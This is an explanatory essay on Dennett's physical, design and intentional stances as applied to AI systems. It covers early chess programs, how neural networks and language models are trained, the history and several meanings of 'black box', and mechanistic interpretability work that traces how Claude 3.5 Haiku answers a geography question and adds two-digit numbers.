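# The design stance and the intentional stance in explaining AI systems

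## Dennett's three ways of predicting a machine

The design stance and the intentional stance are two ways of explaining and predicting what a system does. Taking the design stance means predicting a system's behavior from the functions of its parts, assuming each part works as it should. Taking the intentional stance means predicting its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) introduced both terms in *Intentional Systems* (1971), along with the physical stance, which means predicting a system's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. His opening example was a chess-playing computer.

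The distinction belongs to the philosophy of mind, but people who talk about artificial intelligence (AI) use both kinds of explanation all the time, often without noticing the switch. An engineer may attribute a chatbot's wrong answer to how the software splits words into pieces, while a user may say the chatbot misunderstood the question. These explanations need not conflict, but they can lead to different predictions, and they suggest different remedies. Scholars in science studies, the field that examines how scientific knowledge and machines develop in society, instead explain a computer by its ties to people, institutions and other things.

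### The chess-playing computer

Suppose someone playing chess against a computer wants to predict its next move. What would the player need to know, and what would they have to take on trust?

From the physical stance, the player needs to know the state of every component in the machine and enough physics to trace the effect of a keystroke through the circuits to the printed reply. Dennett grants that this would work in principle, but in practice the number of variables would overwhelm anyone who tried it. People keep the physical stance for breakdowns that one obvious physical fact can explain, such as flood water in the computer or an unplugged cord. Because the physical stance does not assume that the machine is in working order, it is ordinarily the only stance from which anyone can foresee a malfunction.

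From the design stance, the player needs the program. By following its instructions one at a time, the player arrives at the move that the machine will make. The description of the design can be coarse or fine. An engineer may speak of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or go down to multipliers and dividers, or further down to transistors and switches, and each description yields predictions of its own. What the parts consist of does not matter. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the homelier case of an alarm clock: almost anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Breakdown is what defeats such a prediction. Pump the clock full of liquid helium, and only physics will help. (The word "design" also hides an ambiguity, since, as Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) show, one version of the stance presupposes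 a designer with intentions and another does not.)

From the intentional stance, the player needs to know the rules of chess and have some idea of the machine's goals and information, but doesn't need to know its circuits or program. The player works out the most rational move and predicts that the machine will make it. This is much less work than using the design stance, but it assumes more. The machine must work as its designers intended, and the design must be good enough that the machine chooses the rational move. A breakdown therefore spoils predictions from either stance. Poor design spoils only intentional predictions, because someone who follows a bad program step by step will still correctly predict its bad moves.

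Dennett calls predictions made from the intentional stance "very precarious". The player may misjudge what information the machine has, find that no single move is best, or be a weaker player than the machine and miss the move it will find. He considers it a compliment to the programmers of the day that such predictions came true often enough to be useful.

### Too complex for their own designers

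Dennett accepts the high risk of the intentional stance because the best chess programs of 1971 could not be predicted any other way. He writes that they had become "too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance".

Dennett names no program, but MacHack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives an idea of what chess programs could do at the time. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, Greenblatt took an older program and added fifty rules of thumb based on his own knowledge of chess. In 1967 MacHack became the first computer to play against a person in a tournament, and it earned a rating of 1400, the level of a good high-school player. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, puts its memory at 16K and its speed at about ten positions a second. The program was small, and Greenblatt presumably knew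 what every piece of it was for.

The people who wrote the chess programs of 1971 understood how they worked, but could not carry out their calculations during a game. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had described this difficulty two decades earlier in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He observed that the designer of a chess program can calculate the move it will choose in any position, and so can in a sense play as well as it does, but that the calculation would take far too long. A typical position allows about thirty legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand variations, and three moves by each side give about a billion. A machine that scored one position every microsecond would still spend more than sixteen minutes on each move. Dennett's "too complex" is therefore best read as a claim about what a person can work out in time to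 use it.

Dennett holds that the choice of stance is pragmatic, and neither right nor wrong in itself. One can always refuse to take the intentional stance toward a chess computer, he writes, "and accept its checkmates". The same person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it, without inconsistency, because each job calls for a different prediction.

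Dennett calls anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict from the intentional stance an "intentional system". His 1971 definition leaves open whether such a system really has beliefs, though he later took a bolder position on that question. He thought the answer made no difference to prediction, since the calculation is the same whether one speaks of the computer's beliefs and desires or of its "information-store and goal-specifications".

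Saying that a machine made a move because it was the rational move takes the machine's rationality for granted, but a theory of intelligence has to explain how a machine can be rational at all. Dennett compares this to taking out a loan. The theorist borrows intelligence by describing part of a system as reading a message or obeying a command, and repays the loan by finding a mechanism that does the job without any understanding. Dennett describes AI research as working this way, starting with a problem in intentional terms (how to get the computer to consider the right information) and ending with a solution in design terms.

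### The recipe

Dennett later set out the intentional stance as a procedure. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. The predictor then works out what beliefs, and then what desires, it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the predictor predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do to further its goals.

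The intentional stance depends largely on working out what a system ought to believe and want, and Dennett gives rules for doing so. The predictor ascribes to the system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. False beliefs are exceptions, and each needs a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion. For desires, the predictor starts with the obvious ones, which for people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds whatever the system believes to be a means to them. The predictor also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and revises this downward when the evidence demands it.

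Most people follow the recipe without thinking. In an example from Dennett's earlier paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and a piece of cheese at the hole on the right. Anyone can predict that the mouse will go right without knowing anything about mouse brains.

### One position, three predictions

A simple chess position shows how the stances agree and how they differ. The machine plays White and has a king on g1, a rook on d4, and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Its human opponent has a king on g8, a knight on d5, and pawns on a4, e6, f7, g7 and h6. It is White's turn. The rook can capture the knight, but the pawn on e6 would then capture the rook. The rook can also capture the undefended pawn on a4.

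The intentional prediction takes a few seconds. The machine ought to believe that the pieces are where they actually are, and that the pawn on e6 can recapture. It ought to want to win, and so to gain more than it loses in any exchange. A rook is worth more than a knight, so the machine will leave the knight alone and take the free pawn. Dennett gives a similar example, a computer that will not take a knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook.

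For the design prediction one has to know the program. Let it be a simple one that scores positions by Shannon's formula, cut down here to the pieces that matter:

f = 5(R − R′) + 3(N − N′) + (P − P′)

R, N and P are the numbers of White's rooks, knights and pawns, and the primed letters are the same counts for Black. At the start the score is 5 − 3 − 2 = 0. The score after each of three possible moves is as follows.

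| White's move | Score at once | Score after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rook takes knight on d5 | +3 | −2 |
| Rook takes pawn on a4 | +1 | +1 |
| King moves to f1 | 0 | 0 |

The program's move now depends on how far ahead it looks. If it looks only at its own move, it uses the scores in the middle column and takes the knight. If it also examines Black's replies, it assumes that Black will choose the one worst for White, so it uses the last column and takes the pawn. Shannon warned against the shallower program because a score taken in the middle of an exchange is meaningless.

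Of the two programs, the intentional stance thus correctly predicts only the one that looks further ahead. A player who knew nothing about either program could discover this only when a prediction failed. After seeing the machine give away its rook, the player would lower their estimate of its rationality, and after a few more similar blunders would probably conclude that it takes the most valuable piece it can. The player would then have abandoned the intentional stance and be predicting from a rough guess at the program's design. Dennett expected that the more imperfections people found in a system, the less useful the assumption of rationality would be, until they dropped it.

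The physical stance adds nothing useful until something breaks. Shannon's program stores each square of the board as a number, with −1 for a black pawn and 0 for an empty square. If a memory fault changed the number for a4 from −1 to 0, even the better program would have no basis for choosing that capture over a quiet king move, because its data would show a4 as empty. The player at the board and the programmer with the listing would both have confidently predicted the capture, and only someone who had tested the memory could have known that they were wrong.

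### From written rules to trained networks

A person chose every number in Shannon's formula. The piece values were common chess lore, and Shannon described two further coefficients in the full version as his own rough estimates. He thought the main weakness of such a machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested a possible remedy, a higher-level program that would change the coefficients according to the results of games, though the methods he had thought of did not seem very practical. Something like that remedy, on a scale he could not have tried, now produces most of what people call AI.

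A neural network is a mathematical function composed of a great many simple units. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each of them by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function g:

y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is one more adjustable number. The output y becomes an input to other units, usually through many layers. Without g and b, a single unit is a weighted sum, like Shannon's formula.

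The weights come from training. They start out as random numbers, so that the network's first outputs are worthless. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the one wanted, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the loss larger or smaller, and moves each weight a little in the direction that makes it smaller:

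w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The fraction is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for an enormous number of examples, and no one ever decides what a particular weight should be.

Chess programs have gone through this change. Volunteers develop Stockfish, a free chess program, in public. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a second way of scoring positions, to be used alongside the first. The existing method calculated scores from chess concepts that experts had worked out by hand, and the new one used a neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. The developers removed the handmade scoring in version 16.1, but the search through possible moves is still ordinary program code. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish now examines over 500 million positions a second, and it is stronger than any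 human player. Its strength also creates a problem for the intentional stance, one that Dennett foresaw. An opponent can safely predict that Stockfish will win but can't reliably predict its next move, because that would take a player as good as Stockfish.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. For any stretch of text, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss for each example is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed. To write, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the result. Developers then train the model further, on sample conversations and on ratings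 or automatic checks of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Such models have billions of weights, some more than a trillion.

Developers write the code that sets the arrangement of a model's units and the code that runs the training, and they choose the training text. But much the same code could train a model on French novels or on tax law, and none of it specifies how the model should answer a request for a sonnet or a diagnosis. The answer depends on all the weights together. A developer who dislikes an answer usually has no faulty line of code to correct, and has to train the model further or put different instructions into the text it receives.

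Someone who only wants to use such a system therefore has a reason to adopt Dennett's third strategy, the intentional stance. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that the physical and design stances apply to language models but are not the best framework for interacting with them. For a hammer, the intentional stance is the less useful one, because we can ascribe beliefs to a hammer but learn nothing by doing so.

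In principle, a person could still take the design stance toward a language model by working through its arithmetic by hand to get the next token, just as Shannon's designer could work out the next chess move. This would be a prediction at the level of multipliers and adders, and it would be absurdly slow. The design stance is harder to take at higher levels, because nobody gave any single weight a purpose, whereas Greenblatt could have said what each of his fifty rules was for. Dennett remarked in passing that some diagrams are not designs, because they show a thing's parts without showing the function of any part, whether intended by its maker or observed later. A complete list of a model's weights is such a diagram. It records no intended functions because there were none, so anyone who wants to take the design stance at a more useful level must discover by observation what the model's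 parts do.

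## What "black box" means in arguments about AI

People call language models black boxes even though a developer can print out any of their weights. In its broadest sense, a black box is a system that someone knows by its inputs and outputs, and whose inner workings they don't know or don't care about. The phrase is older than modern AI and has picked up narrower meanings, some of which are complaints about companies and governments more than about machines, so two people who agree that AI is a black box may want different things done about it.

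### From radar to cybernetics

In the autumn of 1940, a British mission led by Sir Henry Tizard took a black tin trunk to the United States. It held the cavity magnetron, a device for producing the short radio waves that Allied radar came to depend on. Brittain (1985) tells this story in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age* and at one point calls the trunk the mission's "black box". The media historian Philipp von Hilgers gives the magnetron a prominent place in his history of the term. The trunk's colour doesn't show that engineers took the term from it.

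Electronic engineers had described the black box before the idea had a settled name, and the cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s took it over from them, according to Petrick's *Building the Black Box*. Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its founder, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, had spent part of the war on a device to predict the path of an enemy aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. A gunner cannot question the pilot and has only the plane's track to go by. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) shows that Wiener came to see his predictor as a model of the pilot's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and eventually of much else in nature.

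Wiener admitted that people used "black box" and "white box" loosely. He proposed defining a black box as an apparatus that performs a definite operation on its present and past inputs, even if we know nothing about the structure that performs it. He defined a white box as a similar apparatus built to a definite plan to secure a chosen relation between input and output. Petrick reports that cyberneticians hoped to use white boxes to replicate black ones.

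A language model fits neither definition well. Its developers do build it to secure a chosen relation between input and output, but its weights came from training, so they lack the knowledge that Wiener's engineer would have had from drawing up a plan. (Engineers now use "white box" and "glass box" more broadly, for any model whose working people can follow.)

In The Hedgehog Review, Kevin Hamilton describes the black box of the post-war years as a pair of metaphors, one for the computer and one for human thought, which psychologists had begun to treat as a set of functions performed on sensory data. In an interview, The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*, the historian of science Andrew Pickering contrasts modern scientists, who try to open black boxes, with cyberneticians, who look for ways to get along with them unopened.

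### What an experimenter can learn from outside

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described the problem of the black box. An engineer is given a sealed box, to which he may apply any voltages or shocks he likes, and has to deduce what he can about its contents. The problem sometimes arose literally, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without looking inside, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought that a doctor testing a patient with brain damage and a child learning to work a door handle face much the same task. Xu and Bacon, in *The Ashby Box as Situated Object within Context*, observe that a concept this wide is itself hard to analyse.

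Ashby's experimenter sets the controls, writes down what the dials show, and repeats. In one example the box has a switch with two positions, α and β, and a dial with four possible readings, f, g, h and j. The record has seventeen entries, which give sixteen steps from one reading to the next. Sorting those steps produces this table.

| Reading now | Next reading, switch at α | Next reading, switch at β |
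|---|---|---|
| f | f | h |
| g | j | not observed |
| h | j | h |
| j | f | f |

Whenever the same switch position and reading recurred, the same next reading followed, so the experimenter can conclude that the box behaves like a machine and can predict it. If the switch stays at β, the dial will settle at h, and if it stays at α, at f. The table also has a gap that the experimenter can never fill, because g does not appear in either of the right-hand columns and no setting of the switch will bring the dial back to g once it has left. Ashby points out that such states are common, as when an enemy mine explodes under investigation, or an animal has learned something and no simple procedure will return it to its earlier state.

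Everything an experimenter can learn about a black box comes from rearranging a record of this kind, "all that, and nothing more". The record does not show the wiring. Suppose a circuit has two relays, X and Y, which are switches worked by an electric current, and should conduct only when both are on. The simplest design puts two contacts in a row, one that X closes and one that Y closes. Another design follows X's contact with two parallel branches, one through the contact that Y closes and the other through a contact that X opens when it switches on.

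| Relay X | Relay Y | Current in the two-contact circuit | Current in the branched circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | no | no |
| off | on | no | no |
| on | off | no | no |
| on | on | yes | yes |

The extra branch never carries any current, because X cuts it at the moment X lets current in, so nobody could discover the branch from outside. Ashby, drawing on a result of Shannon's, says that an indefinitely large number of other circuits would behave in the same way. A record of inputs and outputs also does not determine what the box is made of. Ashby describes a heavy wheel turned through a spring and slowed by a trough of liquid, and an electrical circuit that, with its components suitably adjusted, gives exactly the same readings for any sequence of inputs.

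For a language model, nobody could complete the table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of only ten tokens each. The same prompt can also produce different answers, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Ashby's advice for a box whose single steps are unpredictable was to look for regularities in its averages over a long record. Much writing about AI ignores this advice. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, complain that humanities scholars often dismiss a whole system because of one bad reply to one prompt.

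### Four complaints in one phrase

The American law professor Frank Pasquale popularized the phrase in its present use with *The Black Box Society* (2015). His definition is close to Ashby's, in that we can see a system's inputs and outputs but cannot tell how one becomes the other. But Pasquale was writing about the firms that score people's credit, rank their search results and trade in their data, and about how those firms keep their methods secret. He also had the aircraft flight recorder in mind, because the same firms keep detailed records of everyone else.

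"Black box" can mean a system whose structure is partly unknown, or one that its makers sealed to hide its workings from military or commercial rivals. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) finds a tension between these two meanings throughout the term's history. The problem is not limited to computers, since *The Black Box, Animated Idols, and Racialization* (2026) finds that medieval Latin and Arabic writers discussed devices whose workings people could not understand.

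The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew the distinctions between kinds of opacity that most scholars now use in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). A system is opaque to a person who cannot trace its outputs to their causes. Burrell identified three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the person's lack of technical skill, and the way machine learning works at a useful scale. She illustrated the third with a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. She found that its units did not divide the work as a person might, with one detecting a closed loop and another a horizontal bar.

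People also call a system a black box to complain about power, meaning that nobody outside can hold the people who run it accountable. Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and somebody objects that it is a black box. The objection could be any of the following.

| Complaint | What would help |
|---|---|
| Nobody understands how the model arrives at its rankings | Research on the model, or a simpler model |
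| The company keeps the model secret | Disclosure to the public or to an auditor |
| The applicant could not read the model if it were public | Training, or an expert who works for the applicant |
| The applicant cannot hold anyone to account | An authority that can demand reasons and order changes |

Any of these can be true without the others. A lender that scores people by adding up five numbers can keep the formula secret and still understand it fully. A company can release every weight of a large model without its own engineers understanding the model any better. A programmer can understand a published program of fifty lines, but most of the people it affects can't. A city can apply a rule that everyone can read while giving no office the power to hear an appeal.

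Opacity also comes in degrees. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, recall that the philosopher N. R. Hanson described scientific theories as starting out as black boxes, becoming gray boxes when people can make out some of the structure, and ending as glass boxes. Most large AI models are probably gray by now, at least to specialists. (In science studies "blackboxing" means something else again, the process by which people stop questioning a contested fact or machine and simply use it.)

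### Whether the image misleads

Some scholars want to drop the phrase "black box". Offert and Dhaliwal, who work in critical AI studies, a branch of the humanities, write that "AI models are black boxes" sounds like a truism but is about as far from the truth as possible. A chatbot rarely consists of a single neural network, and each new model builds on earlier architectures and often contains all or part of earlier models. A critic who forgets this can only test the system through its chat window, and ends up with what Offert and Dhaliwal call a folk theory, which seems to fit the cases but has no connection with how the system works.

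The published design of an AI system can explain some of its behavior without anyone having to interpret its weights. Chatbots used to be notorious for miscounting the letters in a word, and someone with access only to the chat window might have concluded that they could not count. The design provides part of the explanation, because the network receives tokens rather than separate letters.

Offert and Dhaliwal also ask who benefits from the black box image. It makes firms look as if they had built something beyond human understanding, gives critics something sinister to expose, and justifies the work of researchers who develop tools for explaining AI. Offert and Dhaliwal quote a page from IBM, which sells such tools, saying that not even the engineers who create an algorithm can explain what happens inside it. The suspicion is fair, but a claim can be true even if it benefits the people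 who make it. They also grant that there is no easy way to tell from a network's weights what the model does or what data it was trained on. Their argument refutes the further inference from "we cannot read the weights" to "we have only the inputs and outputs". But outsiders have less of the documented history than the argument suggests, because the companies behind the best-known chatbots keep the weights and much of the detail private.

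On the other side, Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that having access to a neural network's numbers is not the same as understanding it. The calculations may be simple, but so many of them feed into one another that nobody can say what the number 0.42 means at neuron 456. Demichelis recalls Jorge Luis Borges's story of an empire whose cartographers drew a map as large as the empire, which later generations found useless. A full printout of a model doesn't explain it, because an explanation has to leave out most of the detail.

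Ashby would have agreed with that much, although by his definition nothing in a network with published weights is hidden. He held that anyone who knows exactly how each part responds, and how the parts connect, can predict what the whole will do. But he also saw that the work soon becomes impractical, and that the result would often disappoint. If a beginner in astronomy asks what a cluster of 20,000 stars will do, the complete answer would fill many volumes with numerical tables, when the beginner only wanted to know something like whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc.

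Demichelis concludes that full transparency is a vain hope and that people will have to settle for partial interpretations. Those interpretations need not be poor just because individual neurons are unreadable. The voltage on a single transistor means nothing by itself, yet engineers explain computers well by describing larger parts and what they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such parts in trained networks.

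Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, object to the image for a different reason. They say that talk of black boxes assumes that whatever is politically important about an algorithm is hidden in its code, so that people remain powerless until someone opens it. They call this a category mistake, like that of Gilbert Ryle's visitor, who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks to see the university. Knowing how a system works is different from knowing what is at stake in its use. Ride-hailing drivers have learned to game surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, without seeing the algorithm.

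The distinction is sound, but Longo and Kudina infer too much from it when they recommend studying how people already deal with algorithms "rather than" demanding to open the box. If the software that ranks job applicants takes off points for certain postcodes, that is a political fact, and reading the code is the quickest way to establish it. The applicants might never discover it by comparing their experiences.

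### Opening a box and choosing a stance

People take both the intentional stance and the design stance toward both closed and open boxes. Dennett's definitions do not support the natural assumption that the intentional stance goes with closed boxes and the design stance with open ones. The design stance works from a system's function, "irrespective of the physical constitution" of its innards, and one can often know a function without opening the box.

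| | Box closed | Box open |
|---|---|---|
| Design stance | Telling from the dial when an alarm clock will ring | Following a chess program line by line |
| Intentional stance | Playing against a chess computer | Reading its memory to find out where it takes the pieces to be |

The combination in the bottom right corner, opening the box while keeping the intentional stance, is the least familiar. In the earlier chess example, the program's faulty memory showed the square a4 as empty, so its opponent and its programmer both wrongly expected it to take the pawn there. A technician who had read the memory could have predicted its play better by reasoning that the machine wants to win material and believes there is none on a4. Opening the box would have corrected one of the beliefs she ascribed to the machine, but she would still have been predicting from its beliefs and desires.

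Ashby gives an example that seems to be a reason against separating the two questions. In an everyday version of it, a lamp lights when someone presses a green button, but only if they pressed a red one just before. One observer can see inside the box, where the red button sets a latch, and predicts whether the lamp will light from the latch's current position. A second observer cannot see the latch. She can predict the lamp equally well by taking the earlier press into account, and she says that the box remembers it. Ashby comments that she invokes "memory" to make up for being unable to see the latch. He adds that the brain's "foresight" and "intelligence" may seem miraculous only because no one has yet observed all the variables that matter.

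The intentional stance is more than a stopgap for people who cannot see inside a system. The chess programmers of 1971 took it toward machines that were entirely open to them. Ashby himself does not side with either of his observers because, he says, they are describing different systems, one that includes the latch and one that does not. The observer who sees the latch can still call it a memory, as computer engineers do with components of this kind, since finding out how the box stores the event gives him no reason to deny that it stores it.

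Researchers now look inside language models for beliefs much as the technician looked into the chess computer. They give a model true and false statements and test whether the numbers at some layer of the network differ between the two. A difference alone proves little, because the model may not use it, just as the relay circuit did not use its spare branch. To call it a belief, researchers also have to show that changing those numbers changes what the model does, as correcting the entry for a4 would change the chess program's move.

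## The case for the design stance: explaining a trained network by its parts

The weights of a language model, unlike Greenblatt's chess rules, have no intended functions. If a part has a function only when somebody gave it one, the design stance applies to very little of a trained network.

### Functions with and without a designer

Dennett argued that a designer's intentions do not settle what an object is for, since someone may buy an old flat-iron to use as a doorstop. But he also described reverse engineering as working out the original engineers' reasons, and he liked to speak of natural selection as a designer called Mother Nature. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) propose replacing his design stance with two stances.

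In the teleological design stance, the person making the prediction assigns the purposes and functions herself and assumes nothing about anyone else's intentions. After a gas explosion, an investigator may find that an electrical switch gave off the spark and say that it functioned as a detonator, without suggesting that anybody meant it to. In the intentional designer stance, the person making the prediction assumes that some other agent, with goals and beliefs, gave the parts their functions. People usually think of a door buzzer this way, since its engineers wanted it to make a sound so that visitors could announce themselves.

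These stances can give different answers about the same object. Some Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and would work as batteries, so someone reasoning only from what the vessels could do well would conclude that they produced electricity. A rival hypothesis, based on what the makers believed, is that the vessels contained sacred scrolls and the makers used the metals to protect the scrolls against divine terror.

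A person can take both stances toward a language model, though mostly toward different aspects of it. Someone taking the intentional designer stance predicts that a chatbot will refuse to help with a burglary, because its developers wanted it to refuse and trained it accordingly. This stance also covers the parts that engineers planned. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, they included attention layers to move information between the positions of different tokens, and other layers to process the information at each position. But the developers' plans do not show what the units in those layers came to do. Anthropic, which develops Claude, admits in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies its models learn are inscrutable to their developers.

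That leaves the teleological stance for the units. Like the explosion investigator, a researcher who studies them looks for a job that a part does even though nobody assigned it. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought this a legitimate use of the design stance. In *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (1990), he notes that it should work for evolved biological systems as well as for artefacts.

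### Two objections from philosophers

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1987 that Dennett's design level cannot stay separate from the physical and intentional levels. According to Vermaas and colleagues, her argument is based on malfunction, which the design stance assumes to be absent. What counts as malfunction in an artefact depends on what its designers or users intended. If the same is true of organisms, the design level collapses into the intentional one, which conflicts with Dennett's view that organisms owe their design to natural selection. If malfunction in an organism is simply a fact about the organism, Dennett can no longer treat organisms and artefacts alike. He could avoid this by treating malfunction in artefacts as a plain fact about them too, but then the design level collapses into the physical one.

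The dilemma carries over to neural networks. Suppose a group of units usually responds to numbers ending in 9, and one day responds to a 4. We might call this a malfunction because users want correct sums, which brings in intentions. Or we might call it one because it raises the training loss, in which case "malfunction" seems to be shorthand for a fact about numbers. Vermaas and colleagues concede that their distinction does not resolve Baker's dilemma. Still, the dilemma is a bigger problem for the idea that functions form a separate layer of reality than for the predictions people base on them. The investigator doesn't have to decide what functions ultimately are before advising against putting that switch near gas again.

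Ruth Garrett Millikan, another philosopher, raised a difficulty that matters more in practice. She asked readers to imagine an organism that had acquired fully rational dispositions by accident. Anyone who knew this "would be foolish indeed" to expect the appearance of rationality to continue. What justifies the expectation, she argued, is design, by which she meant a history of either engineering or natural selection. The intentional stance therefore rests on the design stance. Dennett accepted the conclusion. (Matthew Ratcliffe holds the reverse, that nobody can think of nature as designed without first imagining a designer with intentions. Vermaas and colleagues reply that this is true only of the intentional designer stance.)

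Training gives a language model the kind of history that Millikan required. If a part of the network helped reduce the loss on sums throughout training, that is some reason to expect it to help with the next sum. But a part that seems to do a job on one prompt may do so by coincidence, and the training history supports fewer predictions about prompts unlike anything in the training data.

### Taking a model apart

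Mechanistic interpretability applies the design stance systematically. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) aim to reverse engineer Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They compare themselves to biologists, who also study intricate mechanisms that arose from a simple process. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

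The researchers start by finding candidate parts. Single units, or "neurons", are poor candidates because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons of the first. Its units, called features, are far more numerous (30 million for Haiku), but only a few are active at a time. The training minimised a loss of this form:

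loss = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

In the first sum, y is the output of the original neurons in one layer and ŷ is the imitation. In the second, a is the activity of a feature, ‖W‖ is the size of the weights through which it acts on the layers above, and λ and c are settings that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second sum is roughly a count of active features. The loss is low when the imitation is close and uses few features at once. The researchers then label each feature by reading passages on which it is active. One feature may respond to Texas, another to words just before the name of a capital.

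The next step is to trace how the features affect one another on a particular prompt. An earlier feature s contributes to a later feature t an amount

A = a × w

where a is the activity of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. All the contributions that reach a feature add up to its total input. To keep the sums this simple, the researchers hold the attention layers fixed, so they can follow the information that moved from one word to another but cannot explain why the model moved it. They also add error terms wherever the imitation departs from the original. The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Discarding the weaker parts typically leaves a tenth of the features and connections between them that still account for about 80 percent of the behaviour, and the researchers sort what remains into labelled groups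 by hand.

An attribution graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from the original model. Without the error terms, the largest imitation of a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. The graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers test by intervening in the original model. They suppress a group of features, or activate another in its place, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

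One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. If that was right, replacing Texas with another state should change the capital. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. If the model had memorised "Austin" as the ending of that sentence, the replacement should not have produced the capital of California.

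Some successful interventions are better evidence than others. The way Lindsey and colleagues intervene guarantees that some effects inside the network will agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

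*ADAG* (2026) reports two-step circuitry very similar to the Dallas result in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with published weights, so the result does not depend on one company's model. It also replaces the hand-sorting with an automatic procedure that groups features and describes them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a different method on the openly available Gemma-2-2B. A language model rewrites the original prompt four or five times, changing the names but keeping the sentence pattern, which helps to show what each feature responds to.

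### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95, its features compute the approximate size of the sum and its last digit at the same time, along separate paths. Schoolchildren instead add the last digits, carry the 1 and add the tens.

| Path | What the features respond to, in order |
|---|---|
| Approximate size | A number near 57 to be added; a number near 36 plus a number near 60; a sum near 92 |
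| Last digit | A number ending in 9; a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9; a sum ending in 5 |

Together the paths determine the answer. The numbers ending in 5 around there are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92. The estimate of the size can be off by as much as four without spoiling the result. (Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a third path, of intermediate precision.)

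To find out what each feature did, the researchers ran the network on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated the feature. A feature that responds to the size of the sum makes a diagonal band, and one that responds to last digits makes a grid. For sums in this range, the plots describe the features completely.

The middle step on the last-digit path works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs such a step. A feature is active when its total input is above a threshold, and the two numbers contribute to that total separately:

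h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + b

Suppose that a single feature, fed directly by the two numbers, were active whenever they added up to 5. It would be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so h(1, 4) and h(2, 3) would both be positive. But the formula implies that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

and so at least one of the totals on the right would have to be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No feature can recognise a sum in one step, and the network has to recognise particular pairs first. An engineer might reason in the same way about why a machine needs a certain gear.

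The interventions largely supported the claim that the two paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the whole last-digit path weakened and the size path stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 would fit the idea that the 9 replaced the missing 6, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for the final 9 are suppressed, and the model answered 91. The experiment therefore doesn't show how to predict the model's answer when one path fails.

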